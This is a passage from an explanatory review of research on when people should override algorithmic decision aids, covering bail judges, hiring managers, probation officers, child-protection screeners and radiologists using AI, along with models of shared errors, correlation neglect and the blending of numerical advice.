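About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar levels of risk, and for defendants who looked similar on everything the algorithm takes into account, so the better judges were not simply more cautious about overriding it.

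Judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, from a report that also contains details the algorithm ignores. The weaker and stronger judges used these details differently. The weaker judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, neither of which predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people about whom court staff had noted a specific warning, such as a threat to a witness, although these details did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger ones to mental health, drug use and money.

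The weaker judges also let unrelated cases affect their decisions. After a hearing for someone arrested for a very serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

Angelova and colleagues counted a judge as strong unless the data showed at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the strong group probably includes some mediocre judges. Still, its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weak group's was 3.5 points above it. A judge's results in the first half of the period predicted those in the second half fairly well, so the differences were not just luck. Years of experience did not predict these differences, but former police officers were less likely than others to be in the strong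 group.

The algorithm, which adds up points for things like age and previous arrests, was also fairly easy to beat. When the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same information, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%. The study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, but its data end in early 2020, and even fewer judges could probably improve on a better model adopted by a city today.

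### Managers who hired against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

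After testing began, 445 managers made 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool was not hired, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. If managers had made exceptions only because they had information the test didn't capture, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Instead, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with job tenures 6% to 7% shorter.

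Exceptions also seem to have removed much of the test's benefit. At workplaces with an average exception rate, people hired after the test was introduced stayed about 26% longer than people hired before it. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, they stayed only about 9% longer.

The researchers could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, but some applicants whom a manager passed over one month got a job at the same workplace later. Among these, greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance. People who are still available a month later may be unusually keen on the job, so they are an imperfect substitute for applicants who were never hired.

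The data also do not show job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant after every green one has declined looks like someone who ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same workplace who chose from similar pools of applicants, and by averaging over each manager's many pools.

There was also no sign that managers were giving up long tenure for faster work. Among the quarter or so of hires with a measure of output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not appear to have hired more productive people. Other qualities the managers might have been looking for, such as being a pleasant colleague, seem unlikely to make up for the shorter tenure in jobs where everyone works alone on a single task.

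### Officers who changed risk levels

The problem of unseen outcomes rarely arises in the same form with probation officers, because the people they supervise already live in the community. Cohen and colleagues used records of 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. A 15-item assessment places each person in one of four risk levels, and officers can change the level with a supervisor's approval. They did so for 10.6% of people, nearly always to a higher level. About half of these changes followed policies for certain groups, mostly people convicted of sex offences, and the rest were at the officer's discretion.

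The table shows the discretionary overrides. It sorts the same 13,228 people first by the level the assessment gave them and then by the level the officer chose, with the share arrested within two years:

| Risk level | Arrested, among people at this level before the override | Arrested, among people at this level after the override | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6,851 | 175 |
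| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 4,426 | 5,169 |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 1,919 | 3,731 |
| High | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32 | 4,153 |

Most of the people whom officers placed in the low/moderate level had started in the low level, and their arrest rate was close to that of low-risk people. Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a person who was later arrested had a higher risk level than one who was not, counting ties as half, so an assessment no better than chance scores 0.5. For the people placed in the low/moderate level, accuracy fell from 0.67 with the original levels to 0.63 with the officers' levels. For all overrides together, it fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

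The larger fall occurred partly because officers moved 93% of the people with a sex-offence override to the highest level. When nearly everyone is at one level, it cannot separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. The policy may also have been meant to keep a close watch on people whose new offence would do great harm, even if it was unlikely, and a count of arrests of every kind does not measure that harm. The discretionary overrides test officers' judgment better, and they made prediction only slightly worse.

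Canadian records show a similar pattern. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) analysed the cases of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the assessment in 15.4% of cases, raising the risk level in 94.1% of these, and the adjusted levels generally predicted new offences less well than the original ones. Caution alone does not explain such results, because prediction also became worse in a smaller Canadian study by Guay and Parent, cited by Cohen and colleagues, in which most overrides lowered the risk level.

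All these studies share a weakness. An override changes how closely an officer supervises someone, and closer supervision may prevent crime. If an officer correctly judges a person dangerous and prevents an offense by supervising them closely, the record shows a high-risk person who did nothing wrong, and the override looks like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that people with overrides have an overall arrest rate of 15.0% whether they are sorted by their old risk levels or their new ones. But both rates cover the same people, so they would be equal whatever effect supervision had.

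*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) estimated how overriding an algorithm affected the chance that people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again within three years. The algorithm had scored people released between 2013 and 2015 from 1 to 10 and assigned them to standard, high or specialized supervision. The study looked at 8,352 people with scores near the boundaries between levels and treated the assignment of parole officers as random. Overrides to a stricter level reduced the chance of a new arrest, while overrides to a more lenient level had no significant effect.

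This is the most favourable result for officers, but it does not show that they knew whom to watch. Stricter supervision might have reduced arrests just as much for people chosen at random. To credit the officers' judgment, we would need to compare their choices with giving the same amount of extra supervision to the people with the next-highest scores. The lenient overrides are easier to defend because they saved staff time without a detectable increase in arrests, though an increase could have gone undetected.

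The Georgia result makes it plausible that some of the federal officers' apparent mistakes were successes, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. Supervision would have had to cut arrests by almost two thirds for the people in the table's new low/moderate group to have been as risky as their new level implied. The difference in Georgia was much smaller, with 55% of people with a stricter override arrested again, compared with 62% of those whose officers followed the algorithm.

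### Screeners with a faulty score

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. For over a year, a technical fault caused the software to read some entries in the county's records as zero, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

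When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% if it was not. Cases scored as highest-risk carried a "mandatory" label, which staff could overrule only with a supervisor's approval. Staff sent 66% of all cases with this label for investigation and 57% of those that had it by mistake, so they were at least a quarter more likely to reject a wrong label than a correct one.

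Staff did take the new tool into account. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%. They were better at noticing that a score was too low than that it was too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. A screener who read about a family's earlier contact with the county had a fact that the faulty score had missed, much like Meehl's observer who knew about the broken leg.

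Nobody investigates the calls that staff screen out, so the study uses the correct score as its standard instead of outcomes. This shows that people can correct a formula when its inputs are wrong, but not that they can improve on one that is working properly. The cases that were investigated offer some further support. Among those with shown scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services in more than half of the cases where the shown score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

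De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that risk is only one reason to investigate. Staff also consider what the caller said, how recently someone visited the family and how many investigations the agency can handle. They may therefore have been sensible to reject some of the correct labels.

### Overrides in medicine

Doctors depart from written guidelines much as judges depart from scores. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and colleagues on guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That work found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But they also cite a finding by Finkelstein and colleagues that physicians and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

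Some recent work on AI in hospitals compares the accuracy of models and staff without testing overrides. Harrison's *AI in the Emergency Department* describes a study in *Science* in which AI diagnosed emergency patients from real hospital notes more accurately than doctors did. Digital Health Insights reports that a model at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, predicted which patients would need admission better than nurses did. The model ran offline for two months and did not influence care, so the nurses had no advice to override.

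### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

Nearly all of these professionals had information that the formula lacked, so extra information alone is clearly not enough. The information has to be a good predictor, and the formula must not already include it. Federal officers gave substance abuse as a reason for about a quarter of their discretionary overrides, but the assessment already scores substance abuse, so an officer who raises someone's level for that reason counts the same problem twice. A warning that a defendant has threatened a witness is closer to a broken-leg case, and the weaker bail judges gave such warnings too little weight.

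Feedback should help people learn which facts matter, but in most of these jobs it is poor. A bail judge may hear that a released defendant committed a violent crime, but never learns that a detained one would have caused no trouble. Poor feedback could explain why bail judges did not get better with experience. In the hiring study, the managers who chose new workers probably did not run the daily work, so they may not have seen how their exceptions turned out. None of the studies changed the feedback people received, so its effect on overrides at work is uncertain.

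A known fault in the aid gives the user a much better reason to override it than a general feeling that a case is special. The Allegheny screeners corrected some wrong scores without knowing the software was faulty. If they had known which records it was reading as zero, they could have checked those entries first and left the other scores alone.

Requiring a second opinion does not seem to guarantee good overrides. In the federal system, officers had to justify each discretionary override in detail and get a supervisor's approval, yet the revised risk levels still predicted arrests less well than the original ones. The supervisors may have been persuaded by the same details as the officers.

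## When the user and the aid make the same mistakes

An override improves on the advice only when the aid is wrong and the user is right. If both are wrong, rejecting the advice replaces one mistake with another. The potential benefit of overrides therefore depends on how often the user is right when the aid is wrong, which cannot be calculated from their separate accuracy rates.

In the earlier example, the aid is right in 70% of cases and the user alone is right in 60%. If their errors are independent, the pair can reach at most 88%, because the user would solve 18 of the 30 cases in every 100 that the aid gets wrong. But if the aid is right in every case the user gets right, the pair can do no better than the aid's own 70%, and overriding the aid can't improve the result.

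The table compares these two situations with an intermediate one, where the user is right in 80% of the cases the aid gets right but only 13% of those it gets wrong. The last row is for a user who accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, and loses no time considering the advice.

| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Aid right wherever the user is |
|---|---|---|---|
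| Both right | 42 | 56 | 60 |
| Only the aid right | 28 | 14 | 10 |
| Only the user right | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Neither right | 12 | 26 | 30 |
| Most the pair could get right | 88 | 74 | 70 |
| Rejection ratio needed to beat the aid | 1.6 | 3.5 | none is enough |
| Correct answers with this user | 74.2 | 68.6 | 67 |

The aid and the user are equally accurate in all three columns, and the user is equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Yet the user scores four points higher than the aid in the first column and lower than the aid in the other two.

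### The threshold with shared errors

The earlier condition for beating the aid used a single *r*, which is no longer enough when errors are shared. Let *r*₁ be the user's accuracy after rejecting correct advice and *r*₂ their accuracy after rejecting wrong advice. By the same reasoning as before, the user beats a policy of always accepting when

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*) > odds(*a*) · (1 − *r*₁) / *r*₂

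Shared errors raise *r*₁ and lower *r*₂. A user who wrongly rejects correct advice will more often reach the correct answer anyway, so the mistake does less harm. But rejecting wrong advice also helps less. When the aid is more accurate than the user, the second effect is larger and the threshold rises. If the user loses no time and rejects advice regardless of whether they can solve the case themselves, the right-hand side is the number of cases where only the aid is right divided by the number where only the user is right. This is 28/18 in the first column of the table and 14/4 in the second.

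A user who is more accurate than the aid can easily outperform it, but the aid can correct few of the user's mistakes.

Real errors do overlap, though perhaps less than in these examples. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people working alone were right in about 73% of the cases the AI got right and 57% of those it got wrong. At least one of the two was right in 90% of cases, and this would have been 93% if their errors had been independent. The overlap raised the rejection ratio people needed from 1.5 to 1.6. These are averages, so the overlap in any one task could be much larger.

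The condition also treats *f* as given, but shared errors probably raise it. A doctor who misreads a shadow on a scan the same way the software does gets a recommendation that matches their own opinion, so they have little reason to question it. On a yes-or-no question, shared errors can do harm only in this way, because anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

### The example from 1989

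Lehner and colleagues presumed that a user and an aid's algorithm draw on a common source of knowledge, so they expected their successes to be correlated. To see how much this mattered, they took their user with acceptance rates of 70% and 30% and assumed that the aid is right whenever the user is. They reported that accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.67 and that such effects were usually small in the problems they had explored. They left these effects out of the rest of the analysis.

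The comparison is wrong in two ways. First, the earlier result for this user was 0.66. The 0.68 comes from a different example, in which the aid is right in 55% of cases. Second, the new calculation assumes the user would be right in 60% of cases, whereas the 0.66 assumed 40%, after the loss of time. This higher accuracy hides most of the harm from shared errors, so correcting only the first mistake would make shared errors seem to help slightly.

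With the same user on both sides, the figures are:

| User's own accuracy after considering advice | Independent errors | Aid right wherever the user is | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no time lost) | 0.742 | 0.67 | 7.2 points |
| 40% (time lost) | 0.658 | 0.61 | 4.8 points |

The general formula for the fall is

*a* · (1 − *a*) · (*h* − *f*) · (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

The first three factors give the benefit of discrimination when errors are independent. Shared errors remove a fraction *r*₁ − *r*₂ of that benefit, which is 86% in the top row of the table and would be about 16% with Berger and colleagues' averages. Lehner and colleagues were therefore right that the effect of shared errors can be small, but only if the overlap is slight or the user can hardly tell right advice from wrong. The effect is largest for users who discriminate well, on whom Lehner and colleagues based their hopes for decision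 aids.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Many users revise their own opinion in light of the advice rather than choosing between the two answers. A doctor, for example, may become more confident of a diagnosis because the software agrees. If both judgments are based on the same X-ray, that agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating two sources as independent when they share evidence.

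Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when this mistake outweighs the benefit of having an AI at all. They start from an identity that holds for squared error and several other common measures of loss:

reduction in the user's error = value the AI's information adds − loss from using it badly

The first term is the improvement an ideal user would get from the AI, given what the user already knows. It is never negative, because an ideal user could always ignore the AI. Whenever assistance makes someone less accurate, the cause is how they combine the AI's advice with what they already know.

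To measure shared evidence, the model imagines a large pool of small, independent clues about an unknown quantity, such as the severity of a disease. The user holds some of the clues and the AI holds others. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the user already has. Each party's precision, τ, is proportional to its number of clues, and τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand. A user who neglects correlation gives the AI's estimate the weight it would deserve if all its clues were new. Their expected squared error is

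1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

with H for the human and A for the AI. The first term would be the whole error if there were no overlap. The second is the penalty for overlap. The user alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has 1/(τ₀ + τ_A).

Suppose the user has twelve clues and the AI has six, four of which the user already knows. Then λ is two thirds. With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, τ_A is 0.5. The user's error is 0.500 without the AI. An ideal user who allowed for the overlap would reduce it to 0.483, but one who treats all six clues as new ends up at 0.507. The AI's information can reduce the error by 0.017, but the misuse adds 0.024, so this user would do better without the AI, even though two of its clues are new.

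### What happens as the AI improves

A stronger AI holds more clues. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as it improves, because an AI that draws more clues at random from the same pool picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in the same proportion. Overlap then describes the field of work, and the AI's strength can vary separately. With τ₀ and τ_H still at 1, so that an AI with a strength of 1 knows as much as the user, the results are:

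| Overlap | User alone is best | User with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | never | strength up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| Middling (0.67) | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. Above one half, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds

τ_aug = (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

and the AI alone beats the assisted user once its precision exceeds

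τ_auto = [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] / 4λ

More overlap raises the first threshold and lowers the second. The two thresholds meet when λ reaches ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 0.75 here. Beyond that point, the user and AI together never do better than the better of the two alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone must eventually win if it keeps improving and users do not learn to combine evidence properly. This requires enough evidence for the AI to find. In the low-overlap row, the AI needs about one and a half times as much evidence as the user has, which it may never get if much of the relevant evidence goes unrecorded, such as a patient's appearance in the consulting room. The user's bias is also not always the reason the AI wins. With an overlap of 0.67, an AI one and a half times as strong as the user already has all the user's evidence, so even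 an ideal user could add nothing.

### Radiologists looking at the same X-ray

The most direct evidence that professionals make this mistake comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. (This is a different group from the Agarwal and colleagues who studied engineers at JetBrains.) The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, CheXpert, was a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it did not use clinical histories. For each possible finding, the AI estimated the probability that the patient had it, and the radiologists gave their own estimates on a slider.

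Most of the radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 68 assessed the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how its prediction changed a radiologist's opinion of a particular image. They measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 at separating patients with a finding from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised the score to 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but on average it did not make the radiologists more accurate, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their deviation from the specialists by 4%.

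There was no average effect because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the losses, since someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared several models of how the radiologists revised their opinions. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence 0.26 of the weight it deserved and their own evidence 0.88, and treated the two as independent. Only this model reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. Under a model in which the radiologists gave the AI too little weight but correctly allowed for shared evidence, the AI would help however uncertain its predictions were.

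An invented case shows how shared evidence can move someone's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 50%. The AI has seen the same shadow and says 30%. If the radiologist treats the AI's estimate as fresh evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. Giving it full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 79%, and even a weight of 0.26 would raise it to 59%. But if the AI has already taken into account everything the radiologist saw, the radiologist has reason to lower their estimate to 30%.

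The researchers estimate that neglecting shared evidence would move radiologists' assessments in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, the AI's prediction increased their average deviation from the specialists by 0.042, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the quarter of cases where the AI should, in theory, help even someone who neglects shared evidence, the deviation fell by 0.095. In the remaining half, where either result is possible in theory, it rose by 0.032.

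This is good evidence of a mistake in combining information, and fairly good evidence that the mistake is correlation neglect. The researchers had not registered the comparison of models in advance, and some other rule of thumb might produce similar revisions. They ruled out one such rule, that radiologists report whichever probability is higher for fear of missing something, because it can't explain why they improved when the AI was sure a finding was absent. Another limitation is that the study used radiologists' opinions as the right answers. If the five specialists misread an image in the same way as the participants, the shared mistake counted as correct. The results held under several other definitions of the right answer, but those also relied on radiologists' opinions.

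### Whether the mistake recurs

The closest follow-ups do not repeat the test on new radiologists. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data using a wider set of 15 findings and found that accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were less accurate alone tended to gain more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy also tended to gain more. The analysis did not examine whether radiologists double-counted evidence.

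Two of the researchers behind the X-ray experiment later tested online participants who judged whether statements were true with the help of predictions from GPT-4o. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, again found that people responded too little to the AI, but for a different reason. Participants gave its predictions about the right weight but were overconfident in their own information. The researchers say this contrasts starkly with the radiology result. The difference may be because a layperson checking a fact shares less evidence with a language model than a radiologist does with software that reads the same image.

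Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between users' and the AI's mistakes directly in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They extended Amin and colleagues' model to right-or-wrong answers and added a number for trust, defined as the weight a user gives the AI divided by the weight it deserves. They applied the model to 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions about mathematics, physics and morality, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with AI.

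The overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and about 0.20 in mathematics, the subject where it was highest. Double-counting can do little damage when the overlap is this small. Kong and colleagues also ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not say how well workers allowed for it. Low trust was the larger problem, at 0.285. When GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, workers took it 70% of the time. Under a simulated rule, they would have taken it 92% of the time, and their accuracy would have risen from 85.1% to 87.7%, slightly below the 88.4% GPT-4o reached alone.

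The stronger model also had the smaller overlap. This is at most weak evidence against the assumption that overlap stays constant as AI improves, because it comes from only two models, made by different companies.

Low trust can protect a user who double-counts. In Kong and colleagues' model, a weak AI starts to harm someone who ignores overlap entirely once the overlap exceeds 1 minus half their trust. That limit is 0.5 for a user with full trust and about 0.86 for one with a trust of 0.285. But a distrustful user also gets less from a strong AI. Persuading people to trust an AI more could therefore help the workers in this study. It could also harm radiologists who read the same image as their software, unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

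Trust can also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% in the second. The researchers can't tell whether the radiologists had learned when the software was right or had begun to defer to it. When the software found no clot, radiologists agreed 97% of the time, but this doesn't show how often they shared its errors, because a clot that both missed would count as agreement.

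### Aids that imitate experts

Many designers of expert systems tried to copy the way human specialists solve problems. Lehner and colleagues suggested, based on their example, that this might be misguided. They thought the effect behind this suggestion was small, but the corrected figures support it much better. If no time is lost, the same user scores 67% with an aid that is right in 70% of cases, including every case the user gets right. The user scores 72% with an aid that is right in only 65% of cases but whose errors are independent of the user's.

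The objection to imitation applies only when an aid copies its users' mistakes. A program that imitates a leading cardiologist's reasoning may be very useful to a general practitioner, whose mistakes are different. Shared errors also do no extra harm if the user accepts all the advice, because the results then depend only on the aid's accuracy.

An aid that imitates how its users think is plausibly easier for them to check, but their discrimination would have to improve a lot to make up for the shared errors. In the middle column of the first table, those errors remove two thirds of the benefit of discrimination, so *h* − *f* would have to triple. That is impossible for a user whose *h* − *f* starts at 0.4, because it can't exceed 1.

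Amin and colleagues recommend training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. Alex Moehring, who worked on the X-ray experiment, made a similar suggestion in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy: train systems on information that people are not already focusing on. This would make the AI's evidence independent of theirs by design. The aim would be to build the best tool for humans, which may not be the most accurate AI.

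The user's and the aid's mistakes probably can't be fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. A blurred X-ray can mislead both a radiologist and a program, even if their other mistakes differ. An aid built to make independent mistakes might also be less accurate alone, which would make it a poor choice for users who accept whatever it recommends. Anyone who always copied the 65% aid in the example would score 65%, five points less than if they copied the aid that shares their mistakes.

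## Advice that can be blended with one's own estimate

A doctor who disagrees with an aid's diagnosis has to accept or reject it, because there is no compromise between pneumonia and a blood clot. But many decision aids give numbers, such as a sales forecast or the likely length of a hospital stay, and the user can choose a figure between the aid's and their own. Averaging the two figures can be more accurate than the aid even if the user has no idea when the aid is wrong. Lehner and colleagues' analysis therefore fails for a user who averages, although they expected it to hold for better and worse solutions too.

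### When the average beats the better source

Suppose a shop manager and a program both forecast weekly sales, and neither tends to be too high or too low. The program is the more accurate of the two. Its errors have a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*, and the manager's have a spread of *k*·*s*, where *k* is at least 1. The correlation between their errors, *ρ*, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The plain average of the two forecasts then has an expected squared error of

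¼·(*s*² + *k*²·*s*² + 2·*ρ*·*k*·*s*²)

Copying the program gives *s*², so the average is better when

*k*² + 2·*ρ*·*k* < 3

If the errors are uncorrelated, *k* can be as high as 1.73, the square root of 3. The limit falls to about 1.30 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1 as the correlation approaches 1, so a less accurate manager can no longer help.

If the program's spread is 10 units and the manager's is 12, the average has a spread of 7.8 when errors are unrelated and 9.5 when their correlation is 0.5. The manager can also give the two forecasts unequal weights:

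| Weight on the program's forecast | Spread of errors, *ρ* = 0 | Spread of errors, *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ignore it) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| 37% | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| 50% (plain average) | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| 80% | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 100% (copy it) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

In the right-or-wrong calculation, accuracy changed along a straight line as the user accepted more advice, so it was always best to accept all of it or none. When the manager blends the two estimates, the error follows a curve with its lowest point between those extremes. The manager doesn't need to find that point exactly. If the two estimates' errors are unrelated, giving the program's estimate any weight between 18% and 100% beats copying it, and if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the range still starts at about 35%.

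When the two sources' errors are unrelated, the best weight on the advice is the user's squared spread divided by the sum of both squared spreads, as Bednarik and Schultze (2015) show in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*. For the manager, that weight is 59%. Using it instead of the plain average reduces the spread by only about 0.1 units, so knowing exactly how accurate each source is adds very little when the two are this similar in accuracy.

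Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If true sales are 100 and the forecasts are 80 and 110, the average is 95, which is closer than either. If the forecasts are 110 and 130, the average misses by 20, midway between their errors of 10 and 30. The average is never worse than picking a forecast at random, and it is better whenever the truth lies between the two. With bell-shaped errors, the truth falls between the forecasts half the time if the errors are unrelated and a third of the time if their correlation is 0.5.

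A manager who chooses one forecast each week would reduce the spread to 6.6 by always picking the closer one. But a manager whose chance of picking the closer forecast is the same every week must pick it about 89% of the time to match the plain average.

### When to ignore a number

The calculation so far assumes that neither source consistently errs in one direction. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, and averaging reliably reduces only the random error. If the program's forecasts are biased upward by 30 units and the person's own estimates are unbiased, the average of the two is still biased upward by 15.

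As a numerical version of the broken-leg case, suppose the shop will close for two days next week and the program's data do not include the closure. If the two forecasts' random errors are unrelated, their average is worse than the manager's own forecast once the program's bias exceeds about 18 units. The manager should then ignore the program or, if they can estimate the sales lost to the closure, subtract those from the program's forecast and average as usual.

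### How far people move towards advice

Researchers measure the use of numerical advice with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, hears 140 from an adviser and settles on 112 has given the advice a weight of 30%. In the three studies in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They also formed a view of an adviser quickly, and advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

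Studies consistently find that people discount advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way from their own estimate towards the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference.

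When the adviser is as good as the user, the best weight for the advice is 50%. But if their errors are unrelated, a user who applies a weight of 37% every time makes combined estimates whose errors have a spread only about 3% larger than the minimum. The shop manager would also beat the program with that weight.

People can average a weight of 37% without applying it every time. A manager who ignores the program in half of all weeks and moves 74% of the way towards it in the others has the same average, but a spread of 10.2 instead of 8.4. Switching like this is worse than always giving the program slightly too little weight, and this manager would do better to copy the program.

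Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people tended to choose either their own estimate or the advice rather than combine them, and that most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged the two. According to Bednarik and Schultze's summary of the four experiments, participants chose one estimate in close to 50% of cases and averaged in about 20%. In most of the remaining cases, they presumably weighted the two estimates unequally.

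In a newer meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues examined over 100,000 observations from 49 studies and found that people most often compromised and rarely adopted advice in full. This seems to conflict with Soll and Larrick's results, but Helmer, Ventura and colleagues count any final estimate between a person's first estimate and the advice as a compromise. By that definition, about half of Soll and Larrick's cases may have been compromises too. The mix of responses also varied widely, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

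People may choose one estimate instead of averaging because they misunderstand averages. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* found that many people think the average of two estimates is no more accurate than a typical one of them. That can't be the whole explanation. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback on past accuracy. The experiment also tested two popular explanations for this difference, that people know their own reasons better and that they think too highly of themselves, and neither was adequate.

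Overrating one's own accuracy does much less harm when blending forecasts than when choosing between them. Bednarik and Schultze analyse users who misjudge the ratio of the two squared spreads. Suppose the shop manager overrates their own relative accuracy threefold on this measure, and so believes their forecasts are about twice as good as the program's when they are worse. If the manager chooses, they always keep their own forecast and their spread stays at 12. If they blend the forecasts using the same false belief, they give the program's forecast a weight of 32% and their spread falls to 8.7. A simple average, which ignores relative accuracy, gives a spread of 7.8.

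### Numerical advice from AI

People seem to weigh numerical advice from AI about as heavily as advice from other people. In a forecasting experiment with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that participants gave advice an average weight of 0.38 when it came from an "enterprise" AI, 0.41 when it came from a "personal" AI and 0.44 when it came from a human expert. All three are close to the range in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, and the differences between them mean little with so few participants.

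Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one that GPT-4o had produced from the same information, and could revise their own. Participants knew only that an AI had made the recommendation.

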